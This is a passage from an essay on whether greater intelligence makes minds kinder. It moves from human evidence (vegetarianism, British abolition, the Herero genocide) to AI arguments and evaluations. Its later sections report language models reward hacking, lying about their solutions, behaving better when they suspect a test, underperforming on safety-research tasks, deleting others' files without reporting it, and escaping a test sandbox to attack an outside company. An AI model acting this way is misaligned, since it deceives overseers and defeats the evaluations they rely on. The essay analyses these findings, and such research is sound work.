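More intelligent people are somewhat more likely to refuse meat. In 2007, Catharine Gale and colleagues reported on 8,170 British people whose intelligence was tested at age 10. A score 15 points higher was associated with 38 percent higher odds of being vegetarian at 30, or 20 percent after the researchers adjusted for class and education. But the great majority of high scorers still ate meat. Only 4.5 percent of the whole group called themselves vegetarian, and a third of those ate fish or chicken.

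### Pinker and the chickens

Whether violence has declined depends heavily on whether slaughtering animals counts as violence. Pinker writes that his subject is violence against "sentient beings", but the examples he lists are crimes against people. People kill about 130,000 land animals for every person who dies by murder or organised violence, and the number of animals killed is rising. On his website, Pinker answers a question about chickens in factory farms by citing five pages of *Better Angels*.

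In that part of the book he describes what he calls the worst thing he has ever done. As a student in 1975 he left a rat overnight in a box that gave it electric shocks, and it died. Within about five years, he says, such indifference had become unthinkable among scientists, and American universities now need a committee's approval to experiment on animals. He also cites bans on blood sports, a fall in the share of Americans who hunt, and new rules against the tightest cages on farms.

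These are real improvements, and the animals did nothing to force them. They came too quickly for rising intelligence to be the direct cause, since scientists were no more intelligent in 1980 than in 1975. Most required little sacrifice from people. Pinker doubted that concern for animals would go as far as the movements for civil rights or women's rights, because people enjoy meat, medicine depends on animal research, and nobody knows exactly which animals are conscious. But he was certain that animals' lives would keep improving. Hens in the European Union have had somewhat better cages since 2012, but so many animals worldwide live in factory farms that the average farm animal is probably no better off than in 1961.

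People have also wiped out species, usually without meaning to. A 2019 assessment by IPBES, an intergovernmental body on biodiversity, found that human actions had driven at least 680 vertebrate species to extinction since 1500, and that about a million species of animals and plants were at risk. Extinctions became more frequent as trade and industry grew, but they may have slowed since. Kristen Saban and John Wiens examined 912 recorded extinctions in a 2025 paper and found that the rate peaked about a century ago. Many of the lost species lived on islands where ships had brought rats, cats or goats. People wanted the land or the trade, and the animals' survival did not matter enough to them to change their plans.

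### Conquest

Societies with better ships, weapons and organisation have also often treated weaker peoples as obstacles. Pinker cites an estimate that the European settlement of the Americas killed perhaps twenty million people, not counting deaths from unintended epidemics.

Mass schooling did not stop Germany from killing defenceless people in its war against the Herero, a cattle-keeping people in what is now Namibia. In January 1904 the Herero rose against the settlers who were taking their land. German troops defeated them in August and drove the survivors into a desert, where soldiers kept them away from the waterholes. In October the German commander, Lothar von Trotha, announced that his men would shoot every Herero in the colony, armed or not, and would no longer take in women and children. A common estimate is that 65,000 of 80,000 Herero died, although the prewar population is uncertain.

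Germany had nearly universal literacy and some of the best universities in the world. Socialists condemned the war in parliament. The chancellor argued that Trotha's order was un-Christian and would damage Germany's reputation, and he persuaded the Kaiser to withdraw it after about two months, but thousands more Herero then died in prison camps.

### Attacking when it is safe

The primatologist Richard Wrangham tries to explain how people can be gentle with their neighbours and brutal towards outsiders in *The Goodness Paradox* (2019). He distinguishes reactive aggression, an angry response to a threat or insult, from proactive aggression, which is planned and can be calm. People show very little reactive aggression for a primate. Wrangham and colleagues had earlier found that chimpanzees attack members of their own group hundreds of times as often as people in small-scale societies do, though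 the two species kill at similar rates.

Wrangham thinks people became calmer because, over many generations, groups of men planned and carried out killings of the most violent bullies. Low IQ scores are linked mainly to impulsive violence, so intelligence may do much less to restrain planned violence like this.

Wrangham's imbalance-of-power hypothesis, which he set out in 1999, is that coalitions attack and kill members of a hostile group when they outnumber them so heavily that they run little risk themselves. In a test in Uganda, Michael Wilson, Marc Hauser and Wrangham played chimpanzees the recorded call of an unfamiliar male. Parties with three or more males called back loudly and approached the loudspeaker together, while smaller parties usually kept quiet. A 2014 study of 18 chimpanzee communities by Wilson and colleagues found that attackers typically outnumbered their victims eight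 to one.

The hypothesis fits raids better than battles, in which soldiers often face a serious risk of dying. But better weapons can make a battle nearly as safe for one side as a raid. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, British and Egyptian troops killed at least 10,000 of their opponents and lost fewer than 50 men.

Low risk doesn't make an attack inevitable. Wrangham's hypothesis also requires hostility between the groups. Bonobos are as closely related to people as chimpanzees are, and they hardly ever kill one another.

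### Britain against the slave trade

Abolition is the strongest evidence of kindness by the powerful. Kaufmann and Pape judge in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* that no country in modern times has paid more for a moral cause abroad than Britain did to suppress the Atlantic slave trade. British ships had carried more than three million Africans into slavery. Between 1791 and 1805 they carried 52 percent of those transported, and British colonies grew more than half the world's sugar. Parliament nevertheless banned the trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to free the slaves in Britain's colonies.

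Kaufmann and Pape estimate that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost it 1.78 percent of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867, and that about 5,000 Britons died, most of them from disease. Ships, courts and diplomacy accounted for 0.05 percent of national income. Nearly all the rest came from lost trade and higher sugar prices, and by 1850 British colonies grew only 15 percent of the world's sugar. By comparison, rich countries gave an average of 0.23 percent of national income in untied foreign aid between 1975 and 1996.

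The government also paid £20 million, about 5 percent of annual GDP, to compensate slave owners. The freed people received nothing, and many had to keep working for their former owners until 1838. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) defends the payment as the only peaceful way to achieve abolition. It also summarises research by Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan on the naval patrols, which freed some 150,000 people but reduced the slave trade only modestly. The largest fall came after Brazil banned slave imports in 1850, partly because the British navy had begun seizing Brazilian ships. When members of Parliament tried to end the expensive patrols, moral conviction was the main factor in who voted to keep them.

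Some historians see more self-interest in abolition. In Walvin and Radburn's *'Slavery had gone unchallenged for two centuries'*, Nicholas Radburn points out that trade with India was overtaking Caribbean slavery, so the empire could survive without it. Britain later attacked and annexed African states whose rulers refused to sign anti-slavery treaties. But Kaufmann and Pape note that for most of the campaign, Britain's West African bases had almost no other use, and that nobody in 1807 could have foreseen the colonies of the 1880s. Self-interest may explain some of the timing, but not why Britain bore sixty years of losses.

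### Why concern widened

The philosopher Peter Singer gave the best-known account of how people come to care about outsiders in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He took the image of a widening circle from the historian W. E. H. Lecky, who in 1869 described concern spreading from the family to the nation, to all humanity and finally to animals. Singer argues that evolution gave people concern for relatives and for those who return favours, and that reasoning then extended it to others. As in Pinker's account, people who have to justify themselves to others can't claim that their own interests count for more, which makes it hard to exclude strangers. Singer applies the same reasoning to the pain of animals.

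Pinker likewise credits John Locke and the Enlightenment philosophers with starting the agitation against slavery. Argument seems to have changed what people believed, but belief alone did not move many to act. According to Kaufmann and Pape, most Britons thought slavery immoral by the middle of the eighteenth century, yet hardly anyone campaigned against it before the 1780s.

The people who then campaigned against slavery were mostly Protestant Dissenters, whom the law barred from the universities. They saw slavery as part of a corruption that also oppressed them at home, and many feared that God would punish England for it. They also held the balance of power between the parties at times when this helped their cause. Some supporters clearly put the victims ahead of their own income, such as the 769 Sheffield cutlers who petitioned against the slave trade in 1789 although they expected to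 lose exports. But a superintelligence would probably not be restrained, as many Dissenters were, by fear of a stronger being who punishes cruelty.

Industrial growth helped the campaign against slavery partly by giving influence to people who had little to lose from abolition. Figueroa and Fouka's *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (2023) examines about 12,000 anti-slavery petitions and finds that more came from places where industry was growing. Only one manufacturer in Parliament had links to slave plantations, compared with 30 percent of members with merchant interests. Manufacturers also spoke more about fairness and harm in debates on other subjects, so their values seem to have differed too. Titled members were, if anything, less favourable to abolition, although only 7 percent of them had links to slave ownership.

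Enslaved people also applied pressure by revolting. Ward (2022), in *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817–32*, calls the Jamaican uprising of 1831–32 the immediate cause of Parliament's vote to end slavery. The abolitionist Thomas Fowell Buxton had warned MPs in 1823 that only justice towards the slaves could keep the West Indies secure. But revolt could also set back reform elsewhere. Blackburn, in *Gunboat Abolitionism*, describes how the slave revolt in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, helped to halt reform in Britain for a time, though the rebels freed themselves.

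Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that the question about animals was whether they could suffer, and Peter Singer has pressed the point since the 1970s. But animals cannot revolt, and almost everyone who eats meat has something to lose by giving it up. The comparison with human victims is imperfect, because many people who accept the argument for human strangers sincerely reject it for chickens. It still suggests that a good argument achieves much less when the victims are powerless and treating them well requires sacrifice.

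People could at least put their case to a superintelligence, as some former slaves did to the British public. Olaudah Equiano's account of his enslavement, published in 1789, went through nine editions in his lifetime and won support for abolition. His readers could already sympathize with a suffering man, so he only had to persuade them that he was one.

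## Can a pattern among humans be carried over to other minds?

Swedish conscripts, American truck drivers and British abolitionists had little in common, but they all had human brains and human emotions and were raised by other people. The argument for benevolent AI depends on a pattern found among such people also holding for machines. Applying a relation found in one population to another is called transfer. It can fail even if violence has declined, smarter people are gentler, and intelligence is the reason.

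### Inside a group and between groups

Suppose researchers could measure ability and care for others in two groups of three minds each.

| | Ability | Care |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90, 100, 110 | 60, 62, 64 |
| Group B | 190, 200, 210 | 10, 12, 14 |

Within each group, care rises by 2 points for every 10 points of ability. But group B has twice the average ability of group A and only about a fifth of its average care, so on a line fitted to all six minds, care falls by almost 5 points for every 10 points of ability. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

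Someone who had studied only group A would expect a mind with an ability of 200 to have a care score of 62 + 0.2 × 100 = 82. The real figure is 12. Care rises with ability in both groups, but it starts from a much lower level in group B. The average member of group B would need another 250 points of ability to reach group A's average level of care.

These numbers are invented, and a second group could just as easily start from a higher level of care. Studying group A more closely would not reveal where the second group starts, and all the evidence on crime, schooling and cooperation comes from group A.

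The human evidence also covers a narrow range of ability, since nearly everyone in the studies had an IQ between about 70 and 150. An IQ score ranks a person against other people, and on a bell curve only about eight people alive today would score above 190, so no IQ score would mean much for a superintelligence. Extending a pattern far beyond the observed range is also risky. For example, children grow about 6 centimetres a year between the ages of five and fifteen, and at that rate they would be nearly four metres tall at fifty. The link between intelligence and crime may change direction even within the human range, since offending rose slightly among the highest scorers in Finland.

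A less obvious problem is that humans all have the same kind of brain, and a study that compares people can detect only the effects of things that differ between them. A farmer who tests fertiliser in a rainy country will find that it increases the wheat harvest, but won't learn what it does in a desert. Almost everyone has some capacity for sympathy, so studies of ordinary people reveal very little about what intelligence does in a mind without any.

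### What transfer requires

In papers published from 2011 onward, the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when researchers can apply a causal finding from one population to another. Researchers need to know which relevant causes differ between the two populations and to have measurements from the new population to adjust for those differences. Everything else must work the same way in both.

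In one of their examples, someone wants to apply the results of an experiment in Los Angeles to New York, where the mix of ages is different. Suppose a treatment helps 10 percent of young people and 30 percent of old people. If half of the people in Los Angeles are old, it helps 20 percent of the population. If three quarters of New Yorkers are old, it should help 25 percent of them. This calculation works if age is the only difference that matters and the experiment included people of every age found in New York.

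For an AI, sympathy might play the part that age plays in this example. Researchers would need to know how intelligence affects behaviour at each level of sympathy, including none, and how much sympathy the AI had. The closest human evidence is discouraging. Among young offenders who scored high on psychopathy, those with higher IQs went on to commit a wider variety of aggressive offences. But even these offenders had human bodies and childhoods, and had reason to fear prison. Nobody has a full list of the ways an AI differs from a person, so nobody can make the adjustment. Intelligence might still make machines kinder, but we can't tell from the human figures whether it would, or by how much.

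### Close neighbours

How much this matters depends on how different an AI would be from a person. Bostrom asks his readers to imagine a space of all possible minds, in which human minds form a small, tight cluster. He compares the philosopher Hannah Arendt with Benny Hill, a British comedian known for bawdy sketches. They seem very different only because people judge them against the range of human personalities. Under a microscope, their brains would show the same layers and types of neuron.

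An AI could be less like people than an alien would be. The alien would have evolved, so it would probably care about food, injury and its offspring, and perhaps about its reputation if it came from a social species. An AI need not care about any of these. Bostrom repeats an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky about old science-fiction magazines, whose covers showed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists apparently assumed that a giant insect would find a woman attractive. People who expect a machine to become kind as it becomes more intelligent may be making a similar mistake.

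Stuart Armstrong, who worked with Bostrom at Oxford, took a different view of human variety in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013). He called the range of human motives vast, listing saints, serial killers, firefighters and conceptual artists. He argued that people who could build a human-level AI could give it any goal a human has ever had, and could then push that goal further, for example by rewarding a saintly AI for ever more saintly behaviour. On either view, the possible goals of AIs extend well beyond those of the people in the studies.

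### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom and Armstrong were both defending the orthogonality thesis, the claim that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. Myers and Everett write in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* that many people seem to tacitly assume the opposite and take better performance as a sign of better morals.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, whether or not the end is sensible. He allows some exceptions to the thesis. A very simple mind might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong concedes that such exceptions make the thesis false if taken literally. He defends a narrower version, in which highly intelligent agents can have almost any final goal that is simple enough to work with and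 does not refer to their own intelligence.

One of his arguments uses an imaginary oracle, an AI that accurately predicts the results of any action. Suppose someone connects the oracle to a less intelligent program whose only goal is to make paperclips. The program queries the oracle about each action it could take and chooses the one that leads to the most paperclips. Together, the two would form a superintelligent system with the same goal. The argument assumes that the oracle would answer honestly whatever people did with its answers, and a superintelligence might not. Still, it is hard to see why an ability to predict the world should work only for someone with good intentions.

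Armstrong also considers the idea that all superintelligences would end up with the same few goals. A designer with immoral goals who knew this would try to prevent it, so the idea is true only if every such attempt would fail.

These arguments are about which minds could exist, so intelligence and benevolence could still be strongly correlated among the minds that people actually build. If 99 of every 100 superintelligences were benevolent, the hundredth would still show that a mind can be highly intelligent without being benevolent. Dung discusses a suggestion of this kind by the philosopher Peter Railton, who thinks that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning about the world may depend on each other. Very intelligent systems would then usually acquire moral abilities too. Dung accepts that this is compatible with the thesis as Bostrom words it, but objects that an ability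 is different from a motive, since a superintelligence might write excellent papers on ethics and care only about paperclips.

Armstrong expects the first AIs to come from particular teams aiming at a narrow range of goals. He says his conclusion is mainly a warning to those teams that high intelligence alone will not give an AI good goals.

Dung has a more practical reason to expect goals and intelligence to be separate in AI. Engineers train many systems by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and adjusts itself to collect more reward. The reward is a number calculated by a rule the engineers choose. With a different rule, the same method produces a program that is just as good at something else. In one boat-racing game, a program learned to go round in circles hitting the same three targets because this earned more points than finishing the race. As it became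 more skilled, it collected more points but came no closer to racing as its designers intended.

People often rethink their goals, but Dung suggests that intelligence and final goals might be independent in AI even if they are not in humans. If so, we would still reach the wrong conclusion about machines from a perfect study of humans. But he leaves open whether engineers could produce all of a superintelligence's abilities with any reward rule they chose. For instance, a system that had to understand and work with people might need a more human kind of training than one that steers a boat in a video game. His reasoning also may not apply to systems trained in other ways.

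### Other mammals

The reader who defended Hall's view on LessWrong in 2012 thought comparisons between animal species supported it. Animals offer a partial check because they vary in intelligence and their brains differ from ours. If intelligence made minds gentler in general, more intelligent species should kill their own kind less often.

*The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence* (Gómez, Verdú and colleagues, 2016) is the largest survey of killing within species. It covers more than four million deaths across 1,024 species of mammal. On average, 0.30 percent of the deaths in a species were of animals killed by members of their own species. Almost 40 percent of the species had records of such killing, and the true figure is probably higher because many animals are poorly studied.

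Closely related species tended to have similar rates. Killing was rare among bats, whales and the rabbit family, and frequent among primates. Gómez and colleagues predicted from humans' position in the mammal family tree that people would cause about 2 percent of human deaths, more than six times the mammal average. Rates were higher in species that live in groups and in species that defend a territory, and humans do both.

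Gómez and colleagues did not measure intelligence, so their results test the idea only roughly. Primates are among the most intelligent mammals, and they kill one another more often than rabbits do. Whales and dolphins are also intelligent, but they seldom kill their own kind. Chimpanzees and bonobos are closely related and both very clever, but their rates differ greatly. The meerkat, a small African mongoose, has the highest rate. Other meerkats cause more than 19 percent of meerkat deaths, according to Why Evolution Is True's *The evolutionary level of human violence* (2016). These results give no sign that intelligence reliably makes a species either gentler or more violent.

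The count includes the killing of infants, and even some deaths of young whose mothers abandoned them, so it covers more than most people would call violence. A low rate is also not evidence of kindness, since bats may have less to fight over.

The human rate has also changed a lot without the basic design of the brain changing. Gómez and colleagues found that prehistoric rates were close to the predicted 2 percent, well below Pinker's 15 percent. They included more populations than earlier researchers and gave larger samples more weight. Rates were higher in most later periods, then fell below the prediction in societies with a state. Living conditions can evidently change how violent a species is as much as a long period of evolution does. Mammals are also far more similar to one another than any of them is to a computer.

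### Machines made of human ideas

The best reason to think that some human patterns will carry over to AIs is that engineers do not pick AIs at random from the space of possible minds. Hall expected AIs to consist "entirely of human ideas". Bostrom accepts that an AI made by copying a particular person's brain in detail might inherit human motives, though copying or later improvements could corrupt them. Armstrong expected early AIs to be as similar to humans as their designers could make them, because the human mind is the only working model of general intelligence.

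Hall's prediction was fairly good, although nobody has copied a human brain. Companies train language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text, most of it written by people. They then train the models further, including with reinforcement learning. In 2012 Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with human-like values. His comparison is now less certain than it seemed, because language models can at least express human values in great detail even though nobody wrote those values down as a list of rules.

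Human writing, however, covers the whole range of human conduct. A model that predicts it well must be able to continue both a letter of condolence and a ransom note. The model learns about both kindness and cruelty from this text, and later training does much to determine which it displays. Dung points out that commercial language models also go through reinforcement learning, so his argument about reward rules applies to them. He also mentions a view that systems trained only on examples cannot have goals. If that is right, a model's goals come largely from the later training, when human culture has less influence than the company's choice of what to reward.

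Sympathy is part of the "animal heritage" that Hall hoped AIs would be free of, and it probably grew partly out of the care that mammals give their young. An AI made only of ideas would know every argument for kindness but might have none of the feelings that lead people to act on them. How AI systems behave in tests is better evidence on this than where their ideas came from.

### Learning to care

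Since 2022 some AI safety researchers have defended a different kind of inference from humans to machines. They argue that the way people come to care about others is the best available evidence about how a machine might, because humans are the only known general intelligences that do. Genes set up a few crude rewards and a way of learning, and the child then comes to value one family above all others, even though genes cannot specify the particular people a child will love. If researchers understood that process well enough, they could try to build a similar one in a machine.

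Critics answer that AIs will not face the evolutionary pressures that produced human empathy. Supporters reply that engineers built aeroplanes without repeating the evolution of birds, and that aeroplanes lift far more than any bird can. They also cite loving parents and people who campaign for animals as proof that a strong mind can care about a weak one.

This is a sensible research programme, and it comes closer than Hall did to meeting Pearl and Bareinboim's requirement, because it looks for the mechanism behind the pattern. But somebody would have to find that mechanism and build it into the machine on purpose. The programme gives no reason to think a machine would start to care just by becoming more intelligent.

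People also differ greatly in how much they care about others, even though they all learn in roughly the same way. Choosing the kinder half of a group ten times in a row leaves about one person in a thousand. Supporters reason that if so little selection makes a large difference, AI designers might be able to go much further. That may be true, but designers would then be working outside the range that anyone has observed.

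### Would evolution make AIs cooperate?

AIs might evolve to cooperate without being designed to. Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, argues that evolving AIs would face the same pressure to cooperate as living things. He imagines foragers whose luck varies from day to day. Two who share their food both survive their unlucky days. If one refuses to share, the other starves, and the one who refused later starves too because no neighbour is left to share with him.

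The rich lose little by sharing because extra resources bring less and less benefit. Suppose well-being rises with the logarithm of what a person owns. If someone with 100 units gives one to a person who has one, the giver loses about 0.01 in well-being and the recipient gains about 0.69. The gift is worth making if the giver values the recipient's well-being at least about 1.5 percent as much as their own. A very rich AI could therefore treat people well even if it cared about them only slightly.

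But it would have to care a little, and its goals would have to benefit less and less from additional resources. A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible values the billionth as much as the first. The human evidence Vallstrom cites is also mixed. In some of the experiments, people gave away a smaller share as the sum of money grew, and in others they became less reluctant to lie when they could gain more by it.

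The foragers share because either may be hungry tomorrow, but a superintelligence might never need human help. Vallstrom thinks an advanced AI elsewhere in the universe would probably help another such AI that asked, if it could do so easily. But he expects it would gain almost nothing from contacting humans, and says people would hardly blame such an AI for failing to help the Neanderthals. Compared with a superintelligence, people today might be in much the same position as the Neanderthals.

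### Human cruelty may not carry over either

If a machine might lack human sympathy, it might also lack human hatred, pride and love of power. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun make this case in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, much as Pinker did in 2015. They argue that intelligence is an adaptation, like horns, and doesn't create a wish to dominate any more than horns do. People connect intelligence with dominance because it helped our primate ancestors gain status. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they didn't need to develop a survival instinct.

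Anyone who rejects Hall's inference on these grounds has to treat the evidence of human cruelty the same way. Factory farms and the Nazi doctors show that intelligence does not guarantee kindness in humans, but they are no basis for predicting what a machine would do. A machine lacks the human motives behind them, such as a taste for meat or the wish to advance a career by joining the Nazi Party.

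Human behaviour that depends less on emotion should carry over better to other minds. In his instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue many of the same means, including survival. A machine built to make paperclips could therefore resist being switched off without any fear of death. By the same logic, wars for land are a better guide to machine behaviour than wars for glory, and trade between equals is a better guide than charity. A machine could also seek power because power is useful, even though Zador and LeCun give a good reason not to expect it to enjoy power.

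Their argument also assumes that AIs will continue to escape natural selection. Other researchers reply that competition could subject AIs to a similar selection. Companies copy and modify the AIs that do well and abandon the rest, so the traits of the successful ones spread. A program that treats "don't break the law" as "don't get caught" has more options than an honest one and might earn more money. One that a company comes to depend on for its daily work is harder to remove. Selfish traits could spread this way without anybody wanting them, and much faster than in animals, because a new version of a program can replace an old one within months or even hours.

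Vallstrom expects this same process to produce cooperation. It might do so among the AIs without giving them any reason to be kind to people they no longer needed.

Buyers also want honest and useful AIs, and this demand selects for better traits. People bred dogs from wolves in a similar way, by keeping the friendlier animals, and the results were good. But the breeders could see which animals were friendly, and a wolf could not pretend to be tame to be kept. Customers may find it much harder to tell a useful AI from one that only seems useful.

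## Do more capable AI systems behave better?

Language models now differ enough in ability for researchers to test whether more capable ones behave better. These comparisons are more relevant to the fourth premise than any study of people, because the subjects are machines. But they cover only models that people can test and retrain, and people may not be able to do that with a superintelligence.

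### What a fair test needs

A fair test of whether more capable AI systems behave better needs many models, because any two can differ in ways other than capability. It also needs a measure of capability, such as scores on hard problems or, more roughly, the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Finally, it needs a measure of conduct, preferably of what a model does when it could gain by behaving badly.

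The hardest part of answering this question is separating the effects of capability from those of safety training. After a model has learned to predict text, companies train it to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and give answers that people rate highly. The companies that can afford the most capable models can usually also afford the most safety training. Safety training is therefore a likely confounder, because it could make the most capable models behave best even if capability had no effect on behavior.

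One solution would be to compare base models, which have had only the first stage of training. But they often answer questions unreliably, so researchers tend to leave them out. Another solution is to change a single model's training while keeping its ability roughly constant.

### Agreement with human judgments

The most systematic evidence for a positive link comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars that cannot avoid killing someone. It collected 40 million decisions from people around the world about whom such a car should spare. The dilemmas differ in nine factors, including the victims' ages, how many there are, and whether they are people or pets.

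Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, put these dilemmas to 52 models. Among open models, which anyone can download, larger ones gave answers closer to people's. But newer versions of a model did not consistently give closer answers than older ones, and many models gave too much weight to particular principles.

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, extended the test to 75 model versions with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters. Each answered 5,000 or 10,000 dilemmas. Takemoto calculated how much each factor changed a model's choices, for example how much more often it spared someone young than someone old. This gives nine numbers for each model and nine for the human participants. The distance *D* between a model and people is the square root of the sum of the squared differences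 between their numbers.

The distance from human judgments shrank roughly in proportion to *S*^−0.10, where *S* is the number of parameters. A model with ten times as many parameters was therefore about 21 percent closer to human judgments, and halving the distance would take about a thousand times as many. Size accounted for half of the variation between models.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, were closer to human judgments than other models of the same size. The advantage was greatest among small models. Takemoto's equation implies that reasoning reduces the distance from human judgments by about 30 percent at one billion parameters, but only about 9 percent at a hundred billion.

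A model can agree with people without being benevolent. The human participants tended to spare people of high social status over people of low status, so a model that matched them perfectly would do the same. The model also gave up nothing by making these choices. Larger models are better at predicting what people write, and this alone could bring their answers closer to human ones.

Takemoto also preferred chat-trained models to base models when selecting which ones to study. The analysis controlled for model family and release date, but neither measures how much safety training a model received. We therefore can't tell from this study whether size would have the same effect without safety training.

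### Cheating on tasks

Cheating is a better measure of conduct. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, without doing the job properly. The program that went round in circles in the boat race did this with no way of knowing what its designers wanted, but language models usually do know. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that cheated on programming tasks despite showing that they understood users would object, and that disavowed cheating when asked about it.

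METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, also tried adding instructions to the task. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces the results. The rate of cheating was 80 percent without extra instructions. It was still 80 percent after a request not to cheat, and rose to 95 percent after a request to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. Saying that the work would help research on Alzheimer's disease lowered the rate only to 70 percent.

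The newest comparison of many models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It tested 20 models as agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks by themselves, in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it. The table gives results for some of the models.

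| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These results offer some support for the view that more capable models behave better. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as the older Opus 5, and Google's Gemini 4 models all cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is from a line of smaller, cheaper models. The four open models, which tend to be less capable than the best closed ones, cheated in 16.6 to 44.1 percent of runs.

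But the ranking also closely matches which company made each model. OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least. OpenAI and Google released GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon a day apart, and Neon cheated ten times as often. That gap is much larger than one would expect from any difference in ability between two leading models, so the companies' training is a more likely explanation. Training could also explain why newer models cheat less than older ones from the same company, since developers have been trying to stop models from cheating.

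Gray Swan's figures are not precise enough to rank the best models. The plausible range for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, which overlaps with the scores of several others, but the difference between 4 percent and 51 percent is too large to be chance. The ranking also depends on the test. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material it reads. This is partly a test of security, but the result is another sign that good scores reflect what each company worked on.

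But a company's stronger model can also behave much worse than the one before it, as an earlier comparison shows. Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, told models to win a chess game against a program far too strong for them. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview tried to win by hacking in 36 percent of 123 runs. Its more capable successor, o3, hacked in 88 percent, in one case by editing the file that stored the position of the pieces. o3 never won a game by playing normally. A hopeless game gives a model an unusually strong incentive to cheat, so these rates are not comparable with Gray Swan's.

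Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that more capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers tests in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into simulated computers while keeping to a set of rules. AISI used another language model to check the records for breaches, and found that every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. AISI concludes that training methods, including those meant to improve a model's values, strongly influence how often a model cheats.

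The models sometimes broke rules they recognised. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out. When AISI later asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time.

Newer models can also get worse in ways that a cheating test would miss. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that GPT-6 Astra did worse on coding tasks presented as safety research than on matched tasks presented as capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol hardly showed this gap.

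Cheating can become more dangerous as models improve, even if its rate stays the same. AISI once gave a model a task that a set-up mistake had made impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's systems, and set off a security alert. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Weaker models might have pursued the same score, but they could not have done so in this way.

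### Behaving well when someone is watching

All these measurements assume that models behave in tests as they would elsewhere. That assumption becomes less safe as models get better at recognising tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), peralice took a task on which Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated and added one line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The model's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent. With the same line, the earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent.

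Fable 5.2 also did very well on a larger set of tests that peralice and colleagues were developing, cheating about 10 percent of the time on average, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5.5, the next best model. At first peralice thought the automatic graders had wrongly flagged the remaining cases as cheating. A closer look showed that the model had lied about its solutions, claiming to have used slightly different numbers from the ones in its code.

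The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. A model told that its behaviour is under examination might also take that statement as a hint about what the user wants, much as a person might. But if more capable models are better at noticing tests, they will look better behaved than they are, and some of the apparent link between capability and good conduct will be false. Being unable to tell whether they are being watched gives people a reason to behave well everywhere, and a model that can tell lacks that reason.

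### Sharing in economic games

Researchers have also had language models play the games that psychologists use with people. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, by Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado (2025), compared reasoning models with models that answer directly. In its public goods game, each player chose between keeping 100 points and giving them to a common fund. The researchers doubled the fund and divided it equally among the players. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each player was tempted to keep the points.

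OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answers directly, gave its points 96 percent of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did so 20 percent of the time. Li and Shirado found the same tendency in models from several companies and across six games, including the dictator game and the prisoner's dilemma. Reasoning models were also less willing to give up points to punish selfish players.

OpenAI trained the two models differently, so they differ in more than reasoning. Li and Shirado therefore also tested GPT-4o alone, with and without an instruction to think step by step before choosing. With the instruction, its cooperation fell by about half, a drop that differences in training cannot explain. Rand similarly found that people who stop to think give less when giving cannot benefit them.

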